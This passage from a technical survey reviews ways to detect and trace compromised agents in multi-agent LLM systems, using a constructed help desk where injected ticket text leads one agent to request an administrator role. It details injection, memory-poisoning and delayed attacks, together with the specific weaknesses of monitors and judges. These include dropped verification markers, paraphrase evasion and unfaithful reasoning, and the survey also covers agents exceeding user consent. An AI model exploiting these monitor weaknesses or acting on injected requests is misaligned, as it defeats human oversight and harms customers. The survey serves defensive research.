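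Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. It identified the call that brought in the hostile text 94.17% of the time, and the paths it reconstructed had a precision of 93.56%. But another detector or a person must first find a suspicious call for it to trace back from. At the constructed help desk, an alert for a role grant could provide that call. AgentTracer also searches only as far back as the latest user request, so it would miss hostile text that an agent had stored during an earlier request.

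### Attacks that pause

A pause can break the path in other systems too. Ho and colleagues describe how malware on a shared server could wait for Hopper's 24-hour limit to pass, then act when Bob next logged in, so that the path would appear to begin with Bob. In AScope, a long delay would leave the first events on a path with almost no weight.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels every file an agent writes with the model interaction that led to it, and a program that later opens the file inherits the label. In the first case study, an agent followed an attacker's request to schedule a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. The operating system ran the program an hour later, when the agent may no longer have been running. In the second, an agent saved a hostile instruction to a file in one session, and another agent obeyed it in the next. AgentLoupe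 traced both attacks to their source and slowed the computer's tasks by at most 8%.

However, labels can spread until they connect almost everything. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels create false links or miss real ones. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar marks, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. When a marked program ends, Agent-Warden also marks the program that started it, even if no data passed between them. This catches short-lived helper programs but also creates some false links.

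Both tools label whole files, so agents' notes would need separate files, just as the entries in a shared ledger need separate nodes.

After reconstructing a path, the operator still has to remove its source. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) considers a research assistant that gave false answers because of a poisoned document. Its log narrowed the cause to the document library, but 1,518 function calls in the program were still possible entry points. The paper's tool, Origin, connects parts of the code to the kinds of source they read. With it, an analyst narrowed the candidates to the correct call in each of eight incidents. The operator would then know which file to delete if the program had logged what that call read, and otherwise the developers would know where to add a log entry. Origin works only on programs with a fixed workflow, so it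 would not help with an orchestrator that chooses its next step as it runs.

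## Finding the compromised agent with graph neural networks

Some detectors score the agents themselves, rather than requests, as a baseline does, or paths, as AScope does. They aim to identify the compromised agent from what each agent writes and which others it exchanges messages with, and to stop it from influencing the rest. Most use a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that takes a graph as its input. Their published results are strong, but they come mainly from groups of similar agents answering quiz questions together, which is very different from one agent asking another to grant an administrator role.

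### One round of message passing

A graph neural network starts with numbers that describe each node. It then updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. The detector does this computation internally, so the agents send no extra messages.

Suppose that in the constructed help desk, the orchestrator gives Intake a ticket, Intake writes to Records and Accounts, and Accounts reports to the orchestrator. One number per agent, from 0 to 1, measures how much its latest message concerns administrator rights. A very simple network could use this rule:

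new value = max(0, own value − average value of the agents that write to it)

| Agent in the constructed help desk | Receives messages from | Own value | Sender's value | Value after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Accounts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Intake | Orchestrator | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Records | Intake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Accounts | Intake | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Intake and Accounts start with the same value. After one round, only Intake stands out, because it brought up administrator rights, while Accounts was answering a message about them. A second round would add information from agents two steps away.

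A real network learns its rule from examples and describes each message with hundreds of numbers. These come from a text encoder, a model that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. In the small example, Intake would also score 0.8 if a genuine administrator had written the ticket, and this weakness matters for real detectors too.

### Training on labelled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a graph neural network on conversations in which they had labelled the attackers. After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard builds a graph from the agents' statements and the messages between them, then estimates the probability that each agent is under an attacker's influence. It deletes the outgoing edges of the agents it flags, so other agents no longer receive their messages.

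In most tests, a group of agents answered multiple-choice or mathematics questions. The normal agents had the same short instruction to work together. The attackers had instructions to argue for a given answer or contradict everyone else. In other tests, the attackers had false information in their memory or passed on an instruction hidden in a tool's output.

The main measure was the share of agents whose output was wrong or malicious. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents answered commonsense questions in a star arrangement, with one agent at the centre. The share was 29.06% before any discussion. After three rounds, it had risen to 48.75% without a defence but was still 29.06% with G-Safeguard, so the detector stopped the wrong answers from spreading.

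G-Safeguard had mixed results against the tool attacks. In the star arrangement, it cut the share from 40.18% to 3.57% for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share rose in all four arrangements tested, for example from 16.67% to 25.00% in the star.

G-Safeguard does not need retraining for larger groups. After training on groups of eight, it reduced the share from 50.77% to 11.54% in a group of 65. Wang and colleagues also tested it on agents with different roles in CAMEL, a role-playing framework, and it identified attackers with more than 80% accuracy. But those agents still answered the same quiz questions.

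### Training on normal conversations only

Few companies have labelled examples of attacks on their own agents, and a detector trained on one attack may miss another. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains only on normal conversations. It creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' messages. For each agent, it uses the agent's own message, the average of its neighbours' messages and the average for the whole group. It learns to place normal agents close together and the noisy ones far away. In use, it gives higher anomaly scores to agents that are less similar, on average, to the others.

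Miao and colleagues also trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on poisoned memory. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with at least 0.94 when it was trained on labelled examples of the attack it was tested on. BlindGuard's AUC on poisoned memory was between 0.73 and 0.79.

A hostile phrase may take up only a few words of a long, otherwise harmless message, so a single description of the whole message can hide it. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces XG-Guard, which scores individual tokens as well as whole messages. It averages all the agents' messages to find the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent is from that theme. It trains on normal conversations, comparing agents with the theme of their own conversation and with that of an unrelated one, so it needs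 no examples of attacks.

The token scores also give an analyst a reason for each alert. In one case XG-Guard highlighted "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlights punctuation.

Pan and colleagues compared the three detectors on agents arranged in a chain, a tree, a star and a random network. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across the four arrangements.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
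|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, commonsense questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 0.98–1.00 | 0.81–0.84 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Prompt injection, school mathematics | 0.98–0.99 | 0.56–0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Tool misuse | 0.98–1.00 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, open questions | 0.98–1.00 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, commonsense questions | 0.95–0.96 | 0.71–0.78 | 0.91–0.96 |

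XG-Guard performs almost as well as G-Safeguard without labels, but it assumes that most agents in a conversation are harmless. If they aren't, the theme reflects the attack. Even with a harmless majority, a few striking words can distort the theme at the token level. XG-Guard corrects for this by giving the token scores less weight, or reversing them, when they disagree with the message scores. When Pan and colleagues averaged the two scores instead, the AUC for tool misuse in the tree fell from 0.996 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

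The design of the tests also made detection somewhat easier for BlindGuard and XG-Guard. Exactly three agents were compromised each time, and the detectors isolated the three with the highest scores. An operator wouldn't know how many agents were compromised. Miao and colleagues tried a fixed threshold instead, and the results were often similar, but in the random network the success rate of memory-poisoning attacks rose from 8.67% to 15.00%.

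### Checking messages before delivery

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard act only after an agent has produced something harmful, by which time it may already have leaked data through a tool. Before an agent reads a message, *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the message would affect the whole system.

In a small initial experiment on six agents, a tool attack on one agent changed no single agent's state (a list of numbers that describes the agent) by more than 3.00%, but it changed the group's combined state by 51.78%. A monitor that checked each agent separately could therefore miss the attack.

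SAIGuard describes each agent by its role, memory, tools and past interactions. It adds the incoming message to the recipient's description, and a graph neural network approximates how the effect would spread, with one round of message passing for each round of conversation. No language model runs during this simulation. A second network, trained only on normal runs, then tries to reconstruct the resulting states. It does this well for familiar states and badly for unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests an attack. The alert threshold is:

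threshold = median error + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a normal run's error from the median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. SAIGuard applies one threshold to individual agents and another to the whole group. It blocks suspicious messages from outside. If someone has tampered with a message between two agents, SAIGuard discards it and prompts the sender to write it again.

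Shi and colleagues tested prompt injection, tool misuse, poisoned memory and tampering with messages in transit, using eight agents and three attacks. The table gives averages over the four kinds of attack and four arrangements of agents.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.62% | 63.78% |
| BlindGuard | 20.29% | 76.07% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.36% | 79.52% |
| XG-Guard | 16.51% | 80.13% |
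| SAIGuard | 5.37% | 89.83% |

The simulation explains only a small part of SAIGuard's accuracy. Without it, the F1 score for detecting poisoned memory fell from 98.68% to 95.95%. Much of the advantage over the other defences probably comes from acting earlier. In these tests, SAIGuard replaced each malicious prompt it detected with a harmless one, whereas the other detectors had to wait for the attacker to send a message. A real help desk has no harmless version of a malicious ticket to substitute, so it would have to hold the ticket back.

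### Reading a model's activations

A compromised agent may write text that gives nothing away. In July 2026, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, presented AcMAS, a detector that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. It doesn't use a graph. AcMAS takes the activations from the model's final layer at the last token of a response and compares them with an average from normal runs:

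divergence = 1 − cosine similarity(activations, normal average)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent whose divergence exceeds 0.12, a threshold chosen using validation data. About 50 normal runs were enough to build the average.

Xu and colleagues tested tool misuse, poisoned memory, and prompt injections that imitated the format and style of ordinary queries. The agents took turns in fixed rounds in some runs, and in others each agent worked independently whenever it had a task, which is closer to how delegation works in practice.

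| Detector | F1, fixed rounds | F1, independent work | False positive rate, fixed rounds | False positive rate, independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93–0.95 | 0.92–0.94 | 4–6% | 5–7% |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69–0.74 | 0.41–0.46 | 20–26% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 0.54–0.58 | 0.31–0.35 | 30–35% | 52–56% |

G-Safeguard does much worse here than in Pan and colleagues' tests, even in fixed rounds. The stealthier injections may explain part of the difference, but G-Safeguard's scores for tool misuse are low too. In each comparison, the researchers tested their own new detector against older ones.

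Xu and colleagues attribute the further drop during independent work to timing, because the graph detectors are designed for agents that each speak once per round. Differences between the agents' roles may also have contributed. The paper describes specialised roles only for independent work, but it also says that both sets of runs used the same roles.

AcMAS needs access to a model's internals, so a company can use it on open-weight models it runs itself but not on models it reaches through another company's interface. Agents that run on different models need separate averages. Detection also gets worse when agents start a new kind of work, until the operator adds 50 to 100 normal runs of that work. An attacker who changed an agent's behaviour slowly enough could make the average drift, as could happen with a baseline that updates automatically. Xu and colleagues leave this problem open.

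### Do the results apply to privileged requests?

All five papers test misinformation in discussions, poisoned memory and tool misuse. In the tests of misinformation and poisoned memory, the attacker usually wins by getting other agents to give a wrong answer, and nobody gains access to anything.

The tool tests are more like the attack on the constructed help desk. In them, a compromised agent passes on a hidden instruction, and the attack succeeds if another agent carries it out. But in G-Safeguard's version, the normal agents share the same instructions and work for the same user, so the attacker doesn't need to reach a particular one. None of the five papers describes a test in which agents hold different permissions, so their results don't show whether a detector would notice Intake asking Accounts to use a permission that Intake lacks.

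The attackers in most of these tests also misbehave throughout the conversation, but a compromised Intake might answer hundreds of tickets correctly and send one malicious request. G-Safeguard represents an agent partly by its earlier statements, which could make a single bad message harder to detect.

A more basic difficulty is that BlindGuard and XG-Guard rely on normal agents resembling each other. Suppose that no agent at the constructed help desk is compromised, and that the orchestrator, Intake and Records are discussing an invoice while Accounts resets a password. The messages from the first three agents have a similarity of 0.8 to one another and 0.3 to the message from Accounts. Each of those three agents therefore has an average similarity of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.63, while Accounts has an average of 0.3. Accounts looks the most suspicious because it has a different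 job.

Miao and colleagues found similar errors even among agents with the same job. On a question about how likely a pupil was to have to hand in his homework, BlindGuard flagged honest agents that set out their calculations in an unusual way. It missed attackers that stayed on the subject and added plausible doubts, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. However, imitation doesn't always evade detection. BlindGuard's AUC was still between 0.76 and 0.84 when attackers had instructions to copy the reasoning behind the correct answer.

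At a help desk, a compromised agent may not need to imitate normal messages, because Intake ordinarily writes sentences like "A verified customer has lost administrator access." The sentence is dangerous when it is false and a stranger caused Intake to write it, but a detector can't learn either fact from the style. Intake's activations might reveal that it is following injected instructions, while Accounts' activations might look entirely normal, since granting roles is its job.

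Developers could adapt these detectors to compare each agent with its own past behavior, or with other agents that do the same work. G-Safeguard's network already accepts information about edges, so developers could also include each request's action, privilege level and origin. None of the five papers tests these changes.

### The cost of isolating an agent

Isolating an agent does little harm when all the agents are answering the same question, because the others can finish without it. When no attack was under way, one group's accuracy was 88.3% to 90.0% with BlindGuard and 90.0% without a defence.

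Specialised agents are harder to replace. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, five agents each did a different part of a research task, such as finding documents or writing the final answer. The share of tasks that produced any final output, right or wrong, fell from 96% to 68% with G-Safeguard and 66% with BlindGuard.

Shi and colleagues point out that the damage is greater when the suspect is central, as an orchestrator is. Miao and colleagues describe a case where BlindGuard isolated the innocent agent at the centre of a star network. This happened to help, because the wrong answer could no longer pass through the centre to the other agents. At the constructed help desk, the same mistake would stop the orchestrator from assigning any work, so locked-out customers would not regain access.

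It might not stop the attack either. If Intake gets the orchestrator to relay its request, the suspicious words appear in the orchestrator's message, so a detector may flag the orchestrator. Intake would stay connected and could ask Accounts directly, since the desk lets any agent write to any other.

Blocking a single message is less disruptive, but asking the sender for a new version helps only if the sender is honest, because a compromised Intake could repeat the request. AcMAS instead shifts a flagged agent's activations towards the normal average and has the model rewrite its response. In the five-agent test, this kept task completion at 96% and reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 5%. The correction has to happen before Accounts acts, because a new response from Intake would not remove a role that Accounts had already granted.

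## Interpreting the messages between agents

A monitor that reads every message between agents may still be unable to tell whether a request is legitimate. In the constructed help desk, Intake sends Accounts the message "A verified customer has lost administrator access. Please restore the role." This message doesn't show who wrote the ticket or whether anyone checked that person's identity.

### The same words under two tickets

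Suppose that on Monday a customer's real administrator submits a ticket because a colleague removed the administrator's role by mistake, and an employee confirms the administrator's identity by phone. On Tuesday a stranger submits a ticket with hidden text. Intake sends Accounts the same two sentences both times.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue that this problem affects the whole field. One of them wrote a plausible legitimate scenario for each of the 45 injection tasks in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and WASP. In one task, for example, the attacker adds an outsider to a software project as its owner, which a company might also do for a new technical lead. The scenarios only had to be plausible, so they don't show how often such requests are innocent. A baseline can supply some of that information, but it can't distinguish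 a legitimate request from an identical malicious one.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, expresses the limit as a formula:

best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases a monitor blocks and the share of good cases it approves. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the records of good and bad cases differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. When TV is 0, no monitor can achieve a balanced accuracy above 50%.

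Suppose 80% of legitimate role requests and 60% of hostile ones at the constructed help desk mention a ticket number, with no other difference between them. TV is then 0.2, so the limit is 60%. A monitor can reach that limit by blocking every request without a ticket number, which stops 40% of the hostile requests and lets through 80% of the legitimate ones. To do better, it needs other evidence, such as a record of the phone call.

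### Summaries that drop the warning

Suppose Intake works correctly and tells the orchestrator, "The person who wrote this ticket says they are an administrator. Nobody has verified this." The orchestrator shortens the message for Accounts to "Restore the customer's administrator role, as authorised." It has kept the claim but dropped the warning, even though no attacker has tampered with it.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect on language models acting as monitors. The test used 40 actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. Some notes labelled the authorisation "UNVERIFIED" and named the agent that claimed it. Others stated only that the action was authorised. The table gives the average approval rate for five of the 11 monitors.

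| Monitor | No claim of authorisation | Claim marked unverified | Claim without the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The first four monitors used the marker, so removing it changed their decisions. Qwen2.5-3B approved almost any request that came with a claim of authorisation, even if the claim was unverified. Most of the models were small, but the largest change was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the two that Hu accessed through an outside service.

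Ordinary agents often remove the warning. Summarisers left it out of 10% to 13% of outputs, and models that compressed text into memory notes left it out of 36% to 90%. When Hu passed claims with the warning through a summariser and then a memory step, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 5% when the warning was intact.

A better summariser kept some wording about verification 98% of the time, up from 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries tended to put the authorisation in the main clause and the caveat in a separate sentence at the end, so the monitors apparently no longer connected the two.

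### Reasons outside the monitor's view

The orchestrator at the constructed help desk might ask Records to "export the billing records for March". An auditor may have requested them in a conversation that the monitor can't see, or a hostile ticket may have prompted the export. The agents can also lack the context to judge a request. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that breaking a task into subtasks can hide the user's intent from the model. In one example, a model ran a malicious script after following a series of such subtasks. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that delegated text can also reach the receiving agent labelled as the user's own request.

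A monitor with too little context can appear to work. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a language model to find them. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the fault-free runs just as often because the text it saw was identical. When it could see the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged every fault of the four types and none of 100 clean runs. These were accidental faults rather than attacks, and a wrong step may be easier to spot than a false claim about a customer's identity.

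### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If an investigator asked Intake about its request, Intake might reply, "The customer passed the identity check, so I asked Accounts to restore access." A compromised agent can lie, and even an uncompromised one may give an explanation that doesn't match what caused its action.

According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that when models used a hint to answer a question, their written reasoning mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. In a test in *Project Ariadne* (2026), an agent that had to start from a premise denying human-caused climate change still reached almost the same answer as before, so its reasoning seems to have justified the answer after the fact. Tools that rely on recorded reasoning, such as AgentTracer, have a weakness because that reasoning may not show how an agent reached its answer.

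Many logs contain no reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe a tool, Watson, that reconstructs what an agent may have been thinking from its inputs and outputs. They caution that the reconstruction is an inference, so an investigator shouldn't treat it as something the agent recorded at the time.

### Context that is too long or too private to keep

One agent might tell another, "As agreed earlier, go ahead with the role change." To interpret this message, the monitor has to find the earlier agreement, which the company may not have stored. Customers put personal details in tickets, so an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required any tool that records prompts and responses to let operators turn the recording off.

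A monitoring model given the full history can miss the relevant part. In *StepShield* (2026), a model that watched for misbehaving agents scored 0.71 out of 1 for intervening in time on runs of 3 to 8 steps, but 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. It scored 0.59 on average with the five preceding steps as context, and 0.55 with the whole history, which also took 850 milliseconds instead of 510. A monitor might do better with a few well-chosen records, such as the original ticket and the result of any identity check, than with a full transcript.

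### Structured fields and provenance labels

Software can remove some of the ambiguity by recording the purpose of a task in fixed fields before the agents start work. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts a session declares its objective, the resources and actions it may involve, and any resources that are off limits. The agents can't change this declaration. If an action falls outside the declaration, the system can refuse it, allow it with extra logging, or allow it and flag it.

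In a constructed example, the company might declare that agents handling a ticket about an invoice may read only one customer's record. Intake's request for an administrator role would then stand out however Intake worded it. But the customer might also mention in the ticket that they are locked out, and fixing that would require more access than the company declared. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that users can't specify in advance every permission an agent may need. Broader declarations would allow for such needs, but they would also permit more attacks.

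As with the fields of a delegation event, the agents shouldn't supply the values. For example, the value of an "identity verified" field should come from the system that performed the check.

Provenance labels address the loss of information between agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that each message between agents carry its verification status and the evidence it cites. The status matters more than the source. In one of Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky actions when the note described the authorisation as "requester-reported", but 16% when the note used the word "unverified". Hu therefore recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, but did not build such a system.

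*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests a framework that keeps each claim separate from its source, evidence and support status as it passes through five stages. This preserved the meaning of claims better than passing on text alone, and led to fewer unsupported additions. The framework doesn't check whether a claim is true or stop agents from passing it on, so the receiving agent still has to act on the support status.

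Deciding which later messages should inherit a label is hard. Conventional tracking tools follow a value as a program copies it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this method fails for agents because they paraphrase and translate what they read, let it influence their actions without repeating it, and may use it in a later session. The help desk could label everything Intake writes after reading a ticket as unverified, but that would cover nearly all of Intake's messages, and the label would either stop ordinary work or staff would learn to ignore it. With the marker intact in Hu's full pipeline test, the three monitors rejected 47%, 57% and 100% of the safe requests.

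### What a signature proves

A digital signature can protect these fields and labels from tampering. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the receiver uses a matching public key to check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed this exact message, so if only Intake's software has the key, the message came from Intake.

A valid signature on a request doesn't show why the Intake agent sent it. If hidden text in a ticket compromises Intake, the agent still has its key and signs the hostile request as usual. An attacker who has stolen the key can also produce valid signatures without involving Intake. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) similarly distinguishes having permission for an action from having a legitimate task that calls for it.

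A signature is more useful when it comes from the system that recorded the relevant fact. In the constructed example, the software that records identity checks could sign a statement that a named customer passed one at 10:02 and asked for a particular role. Accounts could check that statement without trusting Intake's summary. The statement should name the account and expire quickly, or a compromised agent could attach an old statement to a new request. The statement would still be wrong if the attacker had fooled the employee who made the phone call.

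### Comparing a request with the original task

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, designed a system that compares each delegation with the user's original request. (It shares its name with He and colleagues' graph-based detector but is a different system.) Before one agent can delegate to another, a central service has to approve and sign a token that links back to the previous delegation. The system has seven properties:

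| Property | What it would mean at the constructed help desk |
|---|---|
| Authority can only narrow | Intake can't pass on a right to grant roles that it never received |
| Each subtask preserves the original intent | A role grant has to fit the ticket that led to it |
| Policies carry over to every step | A ban on exporting records still applies when the task reaches Records |
| Every action is traceable | The new role leads back to the ticket |
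| Violations have limited effects | Once the service detects a violation, it revokes the tokens that followed from it |
| Agents make only listed calls | Records can't call an outside address that isn't on its list |
| Agents produce only listed types of output | Records can return a billing address but not a profile of the customer |

Fixed rules enforce every property except preservation of intent, which depends on what the text means. Patil checks intent in three steps. First, a filter looks for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate". A small language model then judges whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. Finally, the system overrides a finding of contradiction and lets the request through if the subtask contains an ordinary working word, such as "verify" or "calculate", and no suspicious words.

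The third step reduces false alarms but weakens the check. Suppose the original task is to explain an invoice, and a compromised Intake asks Accounts to "verify the account and restore its administrator role". Even if the model detects that the request contradicts the task, the third step would clear it because it contains the word "verify".

At first, the language model detected 1.7% of malicious delegations. After Patil trained it on 190 examples of government delegations, it detected 88.3%. This figure comes from five-fold cross-validation, which tests a model on each fifth of the examples after training it on the rest. The trained model's false positive rate rose to 12.3%, but the override step kept the full system's rate at zero on Patil's benchmark.

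Against sophisticated paraphrasing, the intent check detected only 3 of 23 attacks (13%). The sample is small, and Patil doesn't specify whether this test used the trained model, so the two percentages may not describe the same version. Still, an attacker who can reword a request has a large advantage. Some wording is ambiguous even when no one is trying to deceive. One of Patil's eight examples, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations", could describe community support or the sale of data to insurers. The trained model found no contradiction in six of the eight.

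The full system did much better, catching all 150 attacks in the benchmark with no false positives among 366 harmless scenarios. The limits on calls and outputs caught all 150 without the intent check, which mainly stops some attacks earlier. However, Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence, and built each kind of attack so that at least one of the three checks could catch it. Patil acknowledges that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted type of output and had harmless wording. The constructed role grant could meet all three conditions, because Accounts must be able to restore roles for genuine administrators.

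The comparison also assumes that the original task is legitimate. At a public help desk, an attacker can submit a ticket that asks for the administrator role. AScope's supervisor has the same problem. Siu and colleagues would therefore check at every step whether the source may give the instruction, whether the overall task is authorised, whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays where it belongs.

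In one help-desk example, an agent investigating a login failure reads a log entry from a false address. The entry contains a claim that a user called Bob is a verified administrator who should get more privileges to test the login. The agent changes its plan and grants Bob the privileges. A monitor that compared the grant only with the agent's new plan would find nothing wrong, even though that plan came from a source with no authority to set it.

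### A language model as judge

A language model can weigh evidence that fixed rules can't interpret. Anthropic uses one to approve or block actions by Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't read tool results either, because they may contain injected text. Without those results, when an agent acts on an identifier the user never mentioned, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

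Delegation needs separate checks before and after the subagent does its work. The judge examines each task before the orchestrator hands it over, because the subagent's own record will show the instruction as a message from the user, not as an agent's choice. When the work comes back, the judge reviews the subagent's actions in case something it read has compromised the subagent. The judge can block the task at the first check, but can only add a warning at the second.

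In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. A judge at the constructed help desk could make the same mistake with a ticket that read "please sort out my account".

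People may be worse than an automated judge at blocking dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. In separate tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the judge's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, mainly because Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. These tests involved a programming assistant working for a trusted user. A help-desk judge would also have to decide whether to trust the person making the request.

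Telling a judge to distrust unverified claims doesn't reliably substitute for giving it better information. When Hu added such an instruction, losing the marker no longer affected two of the Qwen models, but it affected a smaller Qwen model more than before. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B also began to reject many legitimate requests whose authorisation had been verified.

Xu's experiments suggest that a judge needs both the relevant fact and a rule for using it. Language models had to decide whether an assistant had given a customer someone else's personal details. They did no better than chance when the conversation didn't contain enough information to tell. Six models averaged 68.2% when given the correct value from the database but no rule for comparing it, and all six scored 100% when given both. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the task was much simpler than judging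 a delegation.

In the constructed role grant example, the fact would be the signed record of the identity check, and the rule would be that the account and role in the record must match those in the request. Ordinary software could make that comparison without a language model. The judge would still be useful for requests without such a record, such as an unusual export that an employee described only in conversation.

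## False alarms and tests of detectors

A detector can be good at scoring hostile requests above harmless ones and still be of little use, because harmless requests vastly outnumber hostile ones. In a hypothetical example, a large company's agents send each other 100,000 requests a day, of which 5 are hostile. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 4.5 of the hostile requests on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 0.4%. Reviewing each alert for five minutes would take staff more than 80 hours a day.

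People who overlook this effect commit the base-rate fallacy. The general formula is:

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Here π is the share of requests that are hostile, which is 0.00005 in the example. When π is this small, better recall hardly raises precision. Catching all 5 hostile requests would raise it only to 0.5%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 31%.

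### Examining only privileged requests

The company can also examine only the privileged requests. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 requests are privileged, including all 5 hostile ones. At the same rates, the detector raises about 20 false alarms a day and its precision is 18%. Staff could check the alerts in about two hours.

This calculation assumes that the false positive rate is still 1% among privileged requests, which may be optimistic. Many privileged requests are rare, and a detector that looks for rare events will flag them more often than routine lookups. If 200 of the original 1,000 false alarms were for privileged requests, the false positive rate for those requests would be 10% and precision would be 2%.

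The company would also miss attacks that avoid privileged requests, such as copying the customer database one record at a time or leaving a note in shared memory. If 2 of the 5 hostile requests were single-record lookups, the detector would catch an average of 2.7 out of 5, so its true recall would be 54%, even though its recall among privileged requests would still be 90%.

### Attack rates in published tests

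Most published tests contain a far higher proportion of attacks than a company would expect to face. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited 11 evaluations of detectors that search agents' logs for attacks or anomalies. In the test sets that mixed hostile and harmless samples, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share to measure its effect on precision.

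Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent runs. One detector, a simple statistical classifier called a logistic regression, used the tools an agent called and features such as the length of the run. Its AUC was 0.879, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But if attackers had hijacked 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about one in 13. If they had hijacked 0.1% of runs, 0.4% of alerts would be correct.

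Precision also depends on which harmless runs are in the test. At the 2% rate, precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if all of them were hard to distinguish from attacks. For a monitor of privileged requests, the hard cases would include genuine customers who need an administrator role.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck. Its precision was 89% in the earlier comparison with AScope, where 45% of the traces contained successful attacks. In the new tests, AlignmentCheck running on an open-weight Llama model flagged 90.0% of hijacked AgentDojo runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, its precision would be 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged far fewer harmless AgentDojo runs, which raised the estimated precision to 32%, but the estimate for the same model on AgentDrift was only 5.4%.

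The results in *StepShield* are more encouraging. A language-model judge flagged 95.4% of runs in which an agent misbehaved and 5.6% of harmless runs. Agents misbehaved in 8.1% of all runs, so the judge's precision was about 60%. A detector that matched fixed patterns caught 86% of misbehaving runs but flagged 78% of harmless ones, so its precision was 8.9%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict unethical behaviour, uses a similar misbehaviour rate of 8%. It takes that figure from the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for how often models misbehave.

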